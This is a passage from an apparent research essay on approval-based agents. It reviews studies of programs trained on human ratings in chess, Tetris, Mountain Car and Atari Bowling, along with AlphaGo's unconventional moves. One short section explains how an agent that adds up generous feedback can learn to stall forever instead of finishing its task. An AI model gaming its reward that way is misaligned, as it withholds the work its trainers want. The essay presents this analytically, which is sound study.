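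This result is less discouraging for approval than it first appears, because the puzzles were difficult, the wrong moves were tempting and the players were not experts. Zhu and colleagues also didn't ask similar players to solve the same puzzles without a list of moves. If only 5% of those players would have found the best move unaided, 22% would be a large improvement.

After the discussion, the average score rose to 0.552, which by the same assumption means about 34% chose the best move. Stockfish's estimate of the expected result from the chosen moves rose by 8.6 percentage points. The gains in the study's main score were largest for tactical puzzles, where one player can show the others a concrete line. In endgames, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The average score rose in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in the other 114.

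Discussion gave the players both other people's arguments and more time with the position. No group spent the extra time thinking alone, so the experiment can't show which helped. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether a rater like Hugh would do better working alone for several hours than he does in a minute.

People don't always use a better verdict when they are shown one. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* reports an experiment with tournament players in Lebanon in 2023. The players judged which side was better in 20 positions, and by how much, choosing from four answers. They then saw an adviser's evaluation and answered again. They stuck to their first judgments so often that they missed much of the advice's potential benefit, and weaker players missed the most. A sequence of moves might persuade people more easily than a bare verdict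 because they can test it on the board.

Showing raters a continuation could also mislead them, because a bad move looks good if the opponent's reply is weak and the rater doesn't notice. The players in Hebbar and colleagues' study had engine analysis, and all four confidently rejected 29 of the 50 claims. But nobody judged the same claims without the analysis, so its effect is unknown. There seems to be no comparable experiment for Go, although KataGo could be used to check people's verdicts there, as Stockfish is in chess.

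### A study that would settle it

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could take 400 positions from ordinary games and recruit players at several levels, from about 1200 to grandmaster. In each position, some players would choose a move, while others of the same strength would rate how likely each move on a list is to win. The list would include the engine's first choice, the moves people usually play and a few strange moves, whose ratings are likely to be the least reliable. It would not show where each move came from.

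One group of raters would have ten seconds for each move, and a second would have five minutes. A third group would also have five minutes but would see the engine's main continuation, without its evaluation. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of time from the effect of seeing the continuation. Several people should rate each position, and each should rate some positions twice, weeks apart, to show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from individual inconsistency.

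The main result should compare the win probability lost by playing the highest-rated move with that lost by playing the move similar players chose. If the highest-rated moves lose 3 percentage points on average and the players' own moves lose 5, choosing moves by approval would reduce the loss by 2 points per move. If that difference varies by about 10 points between positions, a sample of 400 positions would estimate the average to within about one point.

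Such a short list would make the raters look more accurate than they are, because it leaves out most of the moves they might overrate. They should therefore rate every legal move in perhaps 50 of the positions. The researchers should also have players of the same strength play on from each position, and compare the ratings with the results. A rating that correctly predicts those results is useful to an agent even if it differs from Stockfish's evaluation.

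## How well do programs play when trained on human ratings?

Programs trained on human ratings learn to play sensibly from very little feedback, but most stop improving well below the level that programs can reach when tuned by hand or trained on game outcomes. The clearest exception is a simple bowling video game, in which most of the programs outscored the people who trained them. Chess researchers have used judgments that annotators and commentators had already written, while in Tetris and other video games people have rated a program's actions as it played.

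### Learning chess from annotations

Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, returned to the 86,767 annotated games from their earlier study and used them to retune the engine Cuckoo. It searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a weighted sum,

f(p) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(p).

Each φ_i(p) measures one of 16 features of the position p, such as the difference in material or the safety of the kings, and w_i is the weight of that feature. The original engine used hand-tuned weights, which Wirth and Fürnkranz replaced with weights learned from annotators' verdicts.

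Annotators mark positions as well as moves. The scale for positions has seven steps, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. If an annotator called a game level after move 15 and winning for White after move 25, the later position is better for White. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared all the marked positions within each game, which produced 5.05 million preferences. They didn't compare positions from different games, because one annotator may call an advantage moderate when another would call it decisive.

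They also converted the roughly 190,000 preferences between moves from the earlier study into preferences between the resulting positions. Where the annotator had added a continuation, they used the position at the end of it, since it is hard to judge who is better in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

Each preference restricts the weights. If the annotator prefers p to q, the engine should score p higher, so

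Σ_i w_i (φ_i(p) − φ_i(q)) > 0.

Suppose White has an extra pawn in q, but his king is two units safer in p, and the positions are otherwise alike. Preferring p then means that a unit of king safety is worth more than half a pawn. A standard algorithm, the ranking support vector machine, looks for weights that satisfy conditions like this as nearly as possible.

The retuned engines played useful chess, but they were weaker than the original in tournaments at two seconds a move. Engines trained on a tenth of the games were nearly as strong as those trained on all of them. Engines trained only on judgments of moves were much weaker than those trained on judgments of positions, and combining the two kinds of judgment was no better than using judgments of positions alone.

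The comparison between moves and positions is uneven because even a tenth of the games supplied about 500,000 position preferences, more than twice the total number of move preferences. In their earlier study, which used only move verdicts, Wirth and Fürnkranz found that more data still helped. But five million position preferences contain less information than five million independent judgments would, because a dozen marked positions in one game can yield about 60 comparisons, all from one person's view of that game.

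### Why the retuned engine was weaker

The 16 features can't explain the shortfall, since the original engine used the same features and played better. The other possible causes are the annotations and the method used to fit the weights, and there is evidence that both contributed.

The evidence against the method comes from the earlier study, where the retuned function correctly predicted annotators' preferences between moves 65.1% of the time. The original function, which had not been trained on those preferences, was correct 66.2% of the time, so the algorithm failed to find existing weights that agreed better with the annotators. A neural network that could combine the features in more complicated ways reached 68.7%, but Wirth and Fürnkranz could only use a weighted sum in the engine.

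The retuned engines tended to undervalue material. Wirth and Fürnkranz attributed this to annotators marking only interesting positions, not those in which one side is simply a queen down. To correct this, they took positions that annotators had called decisive, removed a random piece other than a pawn or king from the losing side, and required the new position to rank as even worse for that side.

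These artificial positions increased the number of preferences by about two-thirds. The engines that learned from them always beat the others but still fell short of the original. Adding the final positions of games in which a player had resigned didn't help further.

Such a gap would harm an approval-based agent more, because it needs ratings for absurd moves too. Annotators seldom mark a move that gives the queen away for nothing, but they do mark queen sacrifices that work. An agent trained only on their marks might learn that giving up the queen is usually good.

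### A retuned engine that matched the original

Gomboc, Buro and Marsland (2005), in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, retuned 11 weights of the chess engine Crafty using human verdicts on who was better in a position, and matched the hand-tuned version. Their data included 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of books of annotated tournament games.

Instead of comparing positions only within a game, they compared them across the whole collection. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau,

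τ = (S₊ − S₋) / n,

where n is the number of pairs of positions, S₊ is the number that the engine and the annotators put in the same order, and S₋ is the number they put in opposite orders. Ties count towards n only. The tuning procedure moved each weight slightly up and down, recalculated τ, and shifted the weight in the direction that raised it.

The annotators' verdicts evidently reflected a lot of calculation. Leaving out pairs that either Crafty or the annotators rated as tied, Crafty agreed with them on 63% of pairs when it searched one half-move ahead and 88% when it searched ten. Many of these pairs are easy, such as a win for White against a win for Black, so the 88% figure isn't comparable with the two-thirds agreement on preferences between moves.

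Gomboc and colleagues first set all 11 weights to 50, which made a bishop or knight worth half a pawn. This version scored 2% against the standard Crafty over 400 games. After 300 rounds of adjustment on a sample of 32,768 positions, it scored 51%. Later versions scored between 45% and 50%, although their agreement with the annotators was still rising.

The dip is small enough to be partly luck, but another run showed more clearly that higher agreement doesn't always mean stronger play. Starting from Crafty's standard weights, the procedure came to give great weight to the safety of the program's own king and none to the safety of its opponent's. Agreement rose, while one version's score fell to 34% over 60 games. Some verdicts were much more common than others in the sample, so the procedure had raised overall agreement while becoming less accurate on the rare ones. With a balanced sample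 this no longer happened, and most scores stayed close to 50%.

Crafty also had an easier task than Cuckoo, because the values of its most valuable pieces, the rook and queen, were set by hand rather than learned from the verdicts. Gomboc and colleagues left those two values out of the tuning because in trials they rose even faster than those of the bishop and knight, which suggests that the verdicts did contain information about them. But a match with the standard version shows only that human verdicts can replace hand-tuning of some weights.

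### How much of the strength comes from search

Both engines use human verdicts to judge positions several moves ahead and may choose a move the annotators would have rejected, so neither is a pure approval-based agent.

The search hides weaknesses in the learned evaluations. In their earlier study, Wirth and Fürnkranz also tested a version of Cuckoo that drew new random weights every time it evaluated a position. It was rated 2332 and the original 2966, with the retuned engines in between. These ratings apply only within that group of engines. At these ratings, the random version would score about 2.5% against the original, which is poor but much better than one would expect from an engine with no consistent way of evaluating positions.

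The same fitting method did no better when trained on players' moves instead of annotators' verdicts. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, applied it to games by players rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600, assuming that a player prefers the move he plays to every alternative. All four versions lost to the hand-tuned original. Searching two half-moves ahead, the version trained on the strongest players scored 63.5% against the one trained on the weakest, whereas the strongest players themselves would have scored about 97% against the weakest. The learned value of a queen was little more than five pawns instead of the usual nine, so undervaluing material is not limited to training on annotations.

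### Learning from written comments

Most people who comment on chess write sentences rather than symbols. In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) tried to turn those sentences into ratings. They collected about 300,000 commented moves from an online forum and added more from other sites. They then trained one program to pick out comments about a move's quality and another to decide whether each was favourable. The second program was right about 91% of the time on comments it had not seen. Together, the programs produced roughly 15,000 moves labelled good or bad.

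A neural network then learned to predict the label from the board before and after the move. This is closer to approval than the Cuckoo work, because the verdicts apply to moves. SentiMATE can search, but Kamlish and colleagues say it plans only one move ahead, so in practice it came close to playing the move with the best predicted comment.

SentiMATE played badly. It won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, and the scoring was generous. Because SentiMATE had trouble giving checkmate, Kamlish and colleagues stopped each game after 40 moves and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish evaluated as ahead. A human beginner would nearly always be ahead of a random player by then. SentiMATE also beat DeepChess, a program trained on the results of games, when DeepChess was restricted to looking one move ahead. Neither program varied its play, so the match could consist of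 only two games, one with each colour.

With so few examples, the result is weak evidence of how well a program trained this way could play. A good-or-bad label doesn't distinguish an adequate move from an excellent one, and forum users comment on moves that people actually play, which leaves out most of the blunders a program could make. Some labels were also wrong, as when the program that read the comments classified "an atrocious display" as praise. *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024) applies the same idea to chess textbooks, which are presumably worded more carefully.

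### Rating a program while it plays

Live ratings avoid one problem with annotations, because people rate whatever the program does, including its bad moves. *TAMER: Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2008) presents a method for learning from live ratings. A trainer watches the program play and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing one of two keys. The program never uses the game's score.

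TAMER is almost exactly the kind of approval-based agent that Christiano's essay describes, though it predates the essay by six years. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action in a given state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't try to maximise total feedback over the game, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account.

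They tested it on Tetris, in which pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. A completed row disappears, and the game ends when the blocks pile up past the top. The program chooses where each piece will land. It describes a placement by how it changes 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). If Δφ_i is the change in feature i, the predicted feedback is

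Ĥ(s, a) = Σ_i w_i Δφ_i.

When the trainer gives feedback h, the program adjusts every weight:

w_i ← w_i + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) Δφ_i.

The step size α controls how fast the program learns. Suppose a placement creates two holes, the program predicted feedback of 0, and the trainer gives −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes falls by 0.2, so the program predicts less approval for any later placement that makes holes. If the trainer gives no feedback, the program changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

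The program picks the action with the highest predicted approval and doesn't experiment at random. If it repeats a bad action, the trainer's disapproval lowers that action's predicted approval until another action ranks higher. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found this sufficient in their tests but noted that it fails for actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. Nothing would lead such a program to try a strong chess move that its trainer had never considered.

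Tetris leaves the trainer more than a second for each piece. In faster games, several actions have passed before anyone can press a key, so the 2009 version divides the credit among recent actions. If f(x) is the probability density that a trainer takes x seconds to respond, an action that began t₁ seconds ago and ended t₀ seconds ago receives a share of

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Knox and Stone tried this on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The program acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that a person's rating was equally likely to come at any time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action being rated. The latest action therefore gets no credit for the rating, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

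### The Tetris comparison

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
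| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Human ratings gave the agents a large head start, but the best outcome-trained program eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines.

The head start is less impressive than it looks. The trainers had already trained two agents for practice, in games that aren't counted in the table. The strongest rivals learn in batches, playing as many as 500 games before changing how they play, so their zeros in game 3 reflect this schedule more than their ability. The figures for policy iteration are also doubtful. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone say it started from hand-set weights that cleared about 30 lines a game and reached several thousand lines after roughly 50 games, which doesn't match the table.

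Comparing methods by the number of games played also favours TAMER, because it treats a human's time and a computer's time as equivalent. A computer can easily play thousands of games of Tetris. The number of attempts matters much more where every failure damages a robot or injures somebody, and Knox and Stone had such uses in mind.

The low peak is harder to explain away, because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Average scores varied after that only because the order of the pieces is random. One game of 809 lines noticeably raised the average for game 9.

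Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm, rather than the trainers' knowledge of Tetris, limited how well the agents played. Some programs that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines also chose moves with a weighted sum of similar features, so good weights exist. TAMER adjusts its weights by a step of constant size after each piece of feedback, and other programs that learned this way had also done badly at Tetris.

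They also suggested that TAMER's task is harder than it needs to be. TAMER predicts how much approval each placement will get, but a correct ranking would be enough, as with annotated chess moves. A weighted sum may be able to rank the placements correctly without being able to match the trainer's numbers, and fitting it to those numbers may make the ranking wrong. Learning preferences between placements, as Wirth and Fürnkranz did with positions, would have avoided this.

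Knox and Stone don't report how many lines the trainers could clear themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents played worse than their trainers, as well as them, or better. Nobody checked the trainers' feedback against a strong Tetris program either, which would have shown whether the ratings or the learning needed improvement more urgently.

Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car, and the plateau did not put these agents at a disadvantage. They did better than a well-tuned program trained on outcomes for the first five attempts, and about equally well afterwards. The agents trained by the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout. The task has only three actions and one trick to learn, so a trainer who knows the trick can teach the agent nearly everything it needs.

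### Why the agent shouldn't add up its ratings

It may seem strange that TAMER ignores future feedback, since most learning programs maximise a total. The usual total is a discounted sum,

h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …,

where h₀ is the feedback on the current action and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. TAMER corresponds to γ = 0.

An agent that adds up its feedback may learn never to finish the task if the trainer is generous. Suppose she gives 0.5 for every sensible step and 1 for the step that reaches the goal and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps taking sensible steps forever collects 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while one that finishes at once collects 1. With γ = 0, only the next step counts, so finishing is better, by 1 to 0.5. In chess, an agent that added up its feedback would have a reason to shuffle its pieces in a won position instead of giving checkmate.

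TAMER's creators later tested this directly, in experiments published in 2015. Trainers did tend to give more praise than criticism, and in tasks that ended at a goal, agents that used only immediate feedback learned better. When the researchers made the tasks continue after the goal, agents that looked further ahead could succeed too. Relying only on immediate feedback is therefore a sensible response to how people give praise in games that end, such as chess.

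People's standards also shift. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, so the same action earns less praise later. James MacGlashan and colleagues confirmed in 2017 that feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. A trainer who has been watching terrible moves is pleased by a mediocre one that would annoy them after a run of good moves.

Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

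A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where π is the agent's current policy. Positive feedback means that the action is better than what the agent usually does, and COACH makes that action more likely. In principle this could get past the limit in the example with moves A, B and C, because the trainer would judge C by the agent's follow-up instead of her own. But she would have to recognise that the agent had become better than she was at playing such positions. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH by teaching a robot simple behaviours, which gives no measure of playing strength.

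### Agents that outplayed their trainers

The original TAMER depends on a programmer to choose useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that learns from the picture on the screen, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270.

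A thousand or so key presses are far too few to train a network to interpret screen images, so Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network before the human feedback began. That part learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from them. The trainer's feedback then had to train only the small remaining part, which predicts approval for each of the four possible actions. The program also stored all the feedback and kept relearning from it between key presses.

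Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester by the end. All nine agents at least matched their own trainers, and six did better. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens, but these learned nothing useful.

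This is the most direct evidence that an approval-based agent can outplay its rater, and it fits the theory. Knowing where a ball should go is easier than releasing it from the right place every time, and the agent could apply the trainers' judgement without slips. However, two games are a rough measure of skill, particularly for people who may never have played before, so some trainers might have caught up with a little practice.

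The trainers could also see some of a throw's results before rating it. Deep TAMER applied each key press to whatever the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, so a trainer could wait to see where the ball was heading, and perhaps how many pins fell. Some of that feedback must therefore have reflected results rather than foresight. Chess raters lack this advantage because they would have to wait through much of the game to see a move's consequences.

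Programs trained on game scores did badly at Bowling at the time, scoring between 35 and 70 after days of training, probably because points arrive long after the actions that earn them. But in 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program also trained on game scores, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set, including Bowling.

Also in 2017, Christiano and others published a method in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour. Warnell and colleagues note that it needed about 10 million steps of simulated play, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand. But Christiano's agent learns to maximise the total reward over many steps, as inferred from the comparisons. It can discover its own way to earn that reward, so it is not an approval-based agent.

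### Adding outcomes to approval

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the fast start of human training with the higher peak performance of outcome training. They describe human feedback as much more informative than the game's own reward but, unlike that reward, flawed.

Researchers took TAMER agents that people had already trained on Mountain Car, and tested eight ways of using the agents' predictions of human approval to help a program that learns from the game's reward. One method adds the predicted approval to the reward. Another adds it to the program's action values only when the program chooses an action, so that approval affects what it tries but not what it learns from the result. A third lets the TAMER agent choose some of the actions while the other program learns from the results.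 Several of the eight methods produced better final play and higher total reward than either human training or reward training alone.

In all three of these methods, the human influence shrinks by 2% after every attempt, so it halves in 34 attempts and has practically vanished after 500. Knox and Stone designed it to fade because a permanent influence could change which behaviour the program ends up ranking highest. The trainer's opinions help the program find good actions early, when it would learn very little from outcomes alone, but they don't limit how well it eventually plays. Wirth and Fürnkranz similarly proposed that chess programs trained on annotations should then go through a phase of self-play.

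## Which strong moves do people reject, and can they learn to accept them?

Experts tend to reject strong moves that break a familiar principle and help only much later, such as giving up a queen without an immediate attack. They can learn to accept some of these moves. Professional Go players have played better since strong programs became available, and in a small experiment grandmasters got better at finding a chess program's ideas. But programs trained to win found those ideas first. An agent that followed only its raters' approval would have had to wait for something else to change their minds.

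### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, placing its stone diagonally above one of Lee's. A shoulder hit keeps the opponent away from the centre but lets them take territory along the side.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, thought somebody had relayed the move wrongly and suggested a more normal one that would have supported AlphaGo's stones in the lower right. Ken Regan, the computer scientist behind *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, recounts this in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Regan himself at first thought AlphaGo had played a beginner's move that gave Lee the whole right side. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 minutes to reply.

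Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that a programmer had found the figure in AlphaGo's files and that the move had been at the edge of the program's search.

AlphaGo could still choose it because the search doesn't rely only on what people would play. It repeatedly tries the move with the largest value of

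Q(s, a) + u(s, a),

where Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far and u is a bonus proportional to

P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the predicted probability of the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with 3,000 times the bonus of one with 0.0001. But the more probable move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search can eventually try the less probable one. If that move leads to good results, the search returns to it. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high action value to be chosen.

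Ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive called the move decisive, writing that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win (Hassabis, *From games to biology and beyond*, 2026). But at the time, Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, and Regan cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after Move 37. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) supports the move, recommending the same shoulder hit after one other exchange. That doesn't show how much the move gained, since Redmond's alternative might have been nearly as good.

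An agent trained on the commentators' first reactions would have learned to avoid Move 37 and play something like Redmond's alternative. It would probably also have learned to avoid similar shoulder hits in other positions. Raters today would score the move much higher, but they know that AlphaGo played it and won, so their approval partly reflects the outcome.

A player who gave the shoulder hit a low rating in 2016 may still have accurately predicted their own results with it, as the rater did for move C in the earlier example. If Redmond wouldn't have known how to use the stone, the shoulder hit may have been worse for him than the normal move.

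### Other moves that experts avoided

In *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), DeepMind describes several more moves that go against traditional teaching. The best known is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Experts had long considered this unsuitable for the opening because the textbook continuation gives the invader the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board.

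AlphaGo invaded anyway but left out some of the textbook exchanges, so it kept much of the territory and gave away less influence. The experts may therefore have been right about the sequence they knew, but they undervalued the first move because they had the wrong continuation in mind.

In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge, despite a Go proverb that the second line brings "only defeat". Baker and Fan write that most players would have rejected this instantly. In the Magic Sword, a complicated corner sequence, AlphaGo also chose a variation that most players wouldn't have considered because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, soon tried the variation in a tournament and won.

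Some of these moves make sense only together. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the second game against Lee, lists moves 13 and 15 as further breaches of convention. Move 15 was a threat that players usually save for much later, and Kierulf thought the shoulder hit on move 37 helped to justify it. A rater who approves one move at a time would have had to accept the threat before seeing the shoulder hit.

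The evidence that experts disliked these moves comes mainly from proverbs, textbooks and DeepMind's descriptions of what players would think. Fan Hui, the professional AlphaGo beat in 2015, felt he had to assure readers of *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that one of its moves wasn't a misprint. But nobody seems to have asked a group of professionals to rate such moves before they knew a program had played them.

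Chess has similar cases. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a grandmaster faced a position where White could develop a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, moved it to g5 first. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker, even though White seems to have gained nothing.

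That weakness matters four moves later, when White lets Black take the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White gives up nine points for six. White then goes on developing pieces, with no immediate win. White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. A rater comparing the two bishop moves would have to foresee the queen sacrifice to understand why the detour was worthwhile.

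In another position, White's best plan included giving up a pawn in front of his own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and called the pawn advance "not natural" even after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

### How much do rejected moves matter?

Programs also beat people by making fewer ordinary errors. A player who overlooks a threat would usually agree, once someone pointed it out, that another move was better. An approval-based agent could avoid many such errors, but it couldn't play a strong move that its raters still dislike after considering it.

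Nobody appears to have measured how much of the engines' lead comes from people's ordinary errors and how much from moves that look alien to people. Famous examples are a poor guide, because a program gets little attention for avoiding a blunder. Against club players, ordinary errors probably account for most of the lead, since human masters beat club players easily without playing alien-looking moves. The split is much less clear for world champions.

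Researchers could get a first estimate of how much an engine's strength depends on moves people rarely play by forbidding KataGo any move that its human-imitation network gives a professional less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing. If the normal version were 1,000 Elo points stronger than the best humans and the restricted version 900 points stronger, rare moves would account for roughly a tenth of the lead.

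People may approve of a rare move that they failed to think of, so the researchers would also need ratings. They could show professionals the engine's move next to the move a similar player chose, without saying which is which. Suppose the players' moves in 500 positions lose a total of 1,000 percentage points of winning chances. If raters prefer the engine's move in positions that account for 700 of those points, 70% of the loss came from ordinary errors and 30% from rejecting the engine's moves.

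Today's professionals have studied with engines for years, so their ratings would understate how many strong moves people rejected in 2016. Commentaries published before then would help show what people rejected, especially where the commentator criticised a move that KataGo now recommends.

### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. If the professional's move gave a chance of winning three percentage points lower than KataGo's, it scored 97 out of 100.

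The quality of players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. These moves began to come earlier in the game. The table gives the average quality of moves, in percentage points relative to other moves before strong programs appeared, adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game.

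| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. They improved by 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves. But each game has only one first new move among as many as 60, so those moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could have a larger indirect effect, for instance if players who leave familiar sequences early think harder afterwards. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play.

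The programs very probably caused some of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free engine appeared in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Korean professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the new engines didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

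### Judgement or memory?

Players might have improved just by memorising engine moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that copying could explain why human and engine moves have matched much more often since 2017.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice. The quality of these moves rose too.
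- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well as earlier.
- Players also responded better when an opponent first departed from the engine's recommendations, which should have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.
- New moves came earlier even when they weren't KataGo's choice.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records hardly changed the rise in novelty, so players weren't just repeating those games.

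These results make it unlikely that professionals only memorised whole sequences, but they don't rule out other kinds of copying. A move that KataGo ranks second may rank first in another engine, or in KataGo at a different setting. Players can also memorise a corner pattern, such as the 3-3 invasion, and use it when the rest of the board is new.

In positions they had studied, an approval-based agent's raters would only need to remember which moves to approve. In unfamiliar positions, they would need to understand when a move works. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that people make better decisions when they see an engine's reasoning. An engine's main continuation shows the follow-up to a strange move, which is what players got wrong when they used to judge the 3-3 invasion.

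Even after this improvement, people remain far weaker than the best programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That gap may be exaggerated, because AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, a Korean grandmaster, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. In *Go Lives*, Lantz compares this handicap to getting about one extra move at the start.

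### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people AlphaZero's ideas directly. They looked for patterns in its network that distinguished the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero and that seemed to be represented better in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. They paired each pattern, or concept, with example positions and AlphaZero's moves.

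Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
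| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

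The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may have realised only that the puzzles called for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied equally strange moves based on other concepts would have helped to show which the grandmasters had learned.

The grandmasters described ideas they had missed as "clever" and "very nice" after seeing the solutions. This suggests that people can come to approve of moves they wouldn't have found. However, the grandmasters knew the solutions came from AlphaZero, and they might have judged the same moves more harshly if they had come from an unknown club player.

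In both Go and chess, the new ideas came from programs trained on outcomes. People who learned these ideas became better potential raters, which raised the limit on how well an approval-based agent could play. Such an agent could now learn the 3-3 invasion from the ratings of professionals who would have taught it to avoid the move in 2015.

### Errors that people can still see

Human objections to a strong program's moves are sometimes correct. Lee won the fourth game after his move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Commentators called the move brilliant and recognised AlphaGo's reply as a mistake, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). By the next day, Redmond was convinced that Lee's move shouldn't have worked, but he still thought AlphaGo's reply was a fatal error (*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock,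 2016). DeepMind's team was trying to find out what had gone wrong.

In the fifth game, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a similar mistake, but AlphaGo won, and Google suggested the move might have been a creative new idea. So commentators first reacted the same way to a losing error, a possible error and Move 37.

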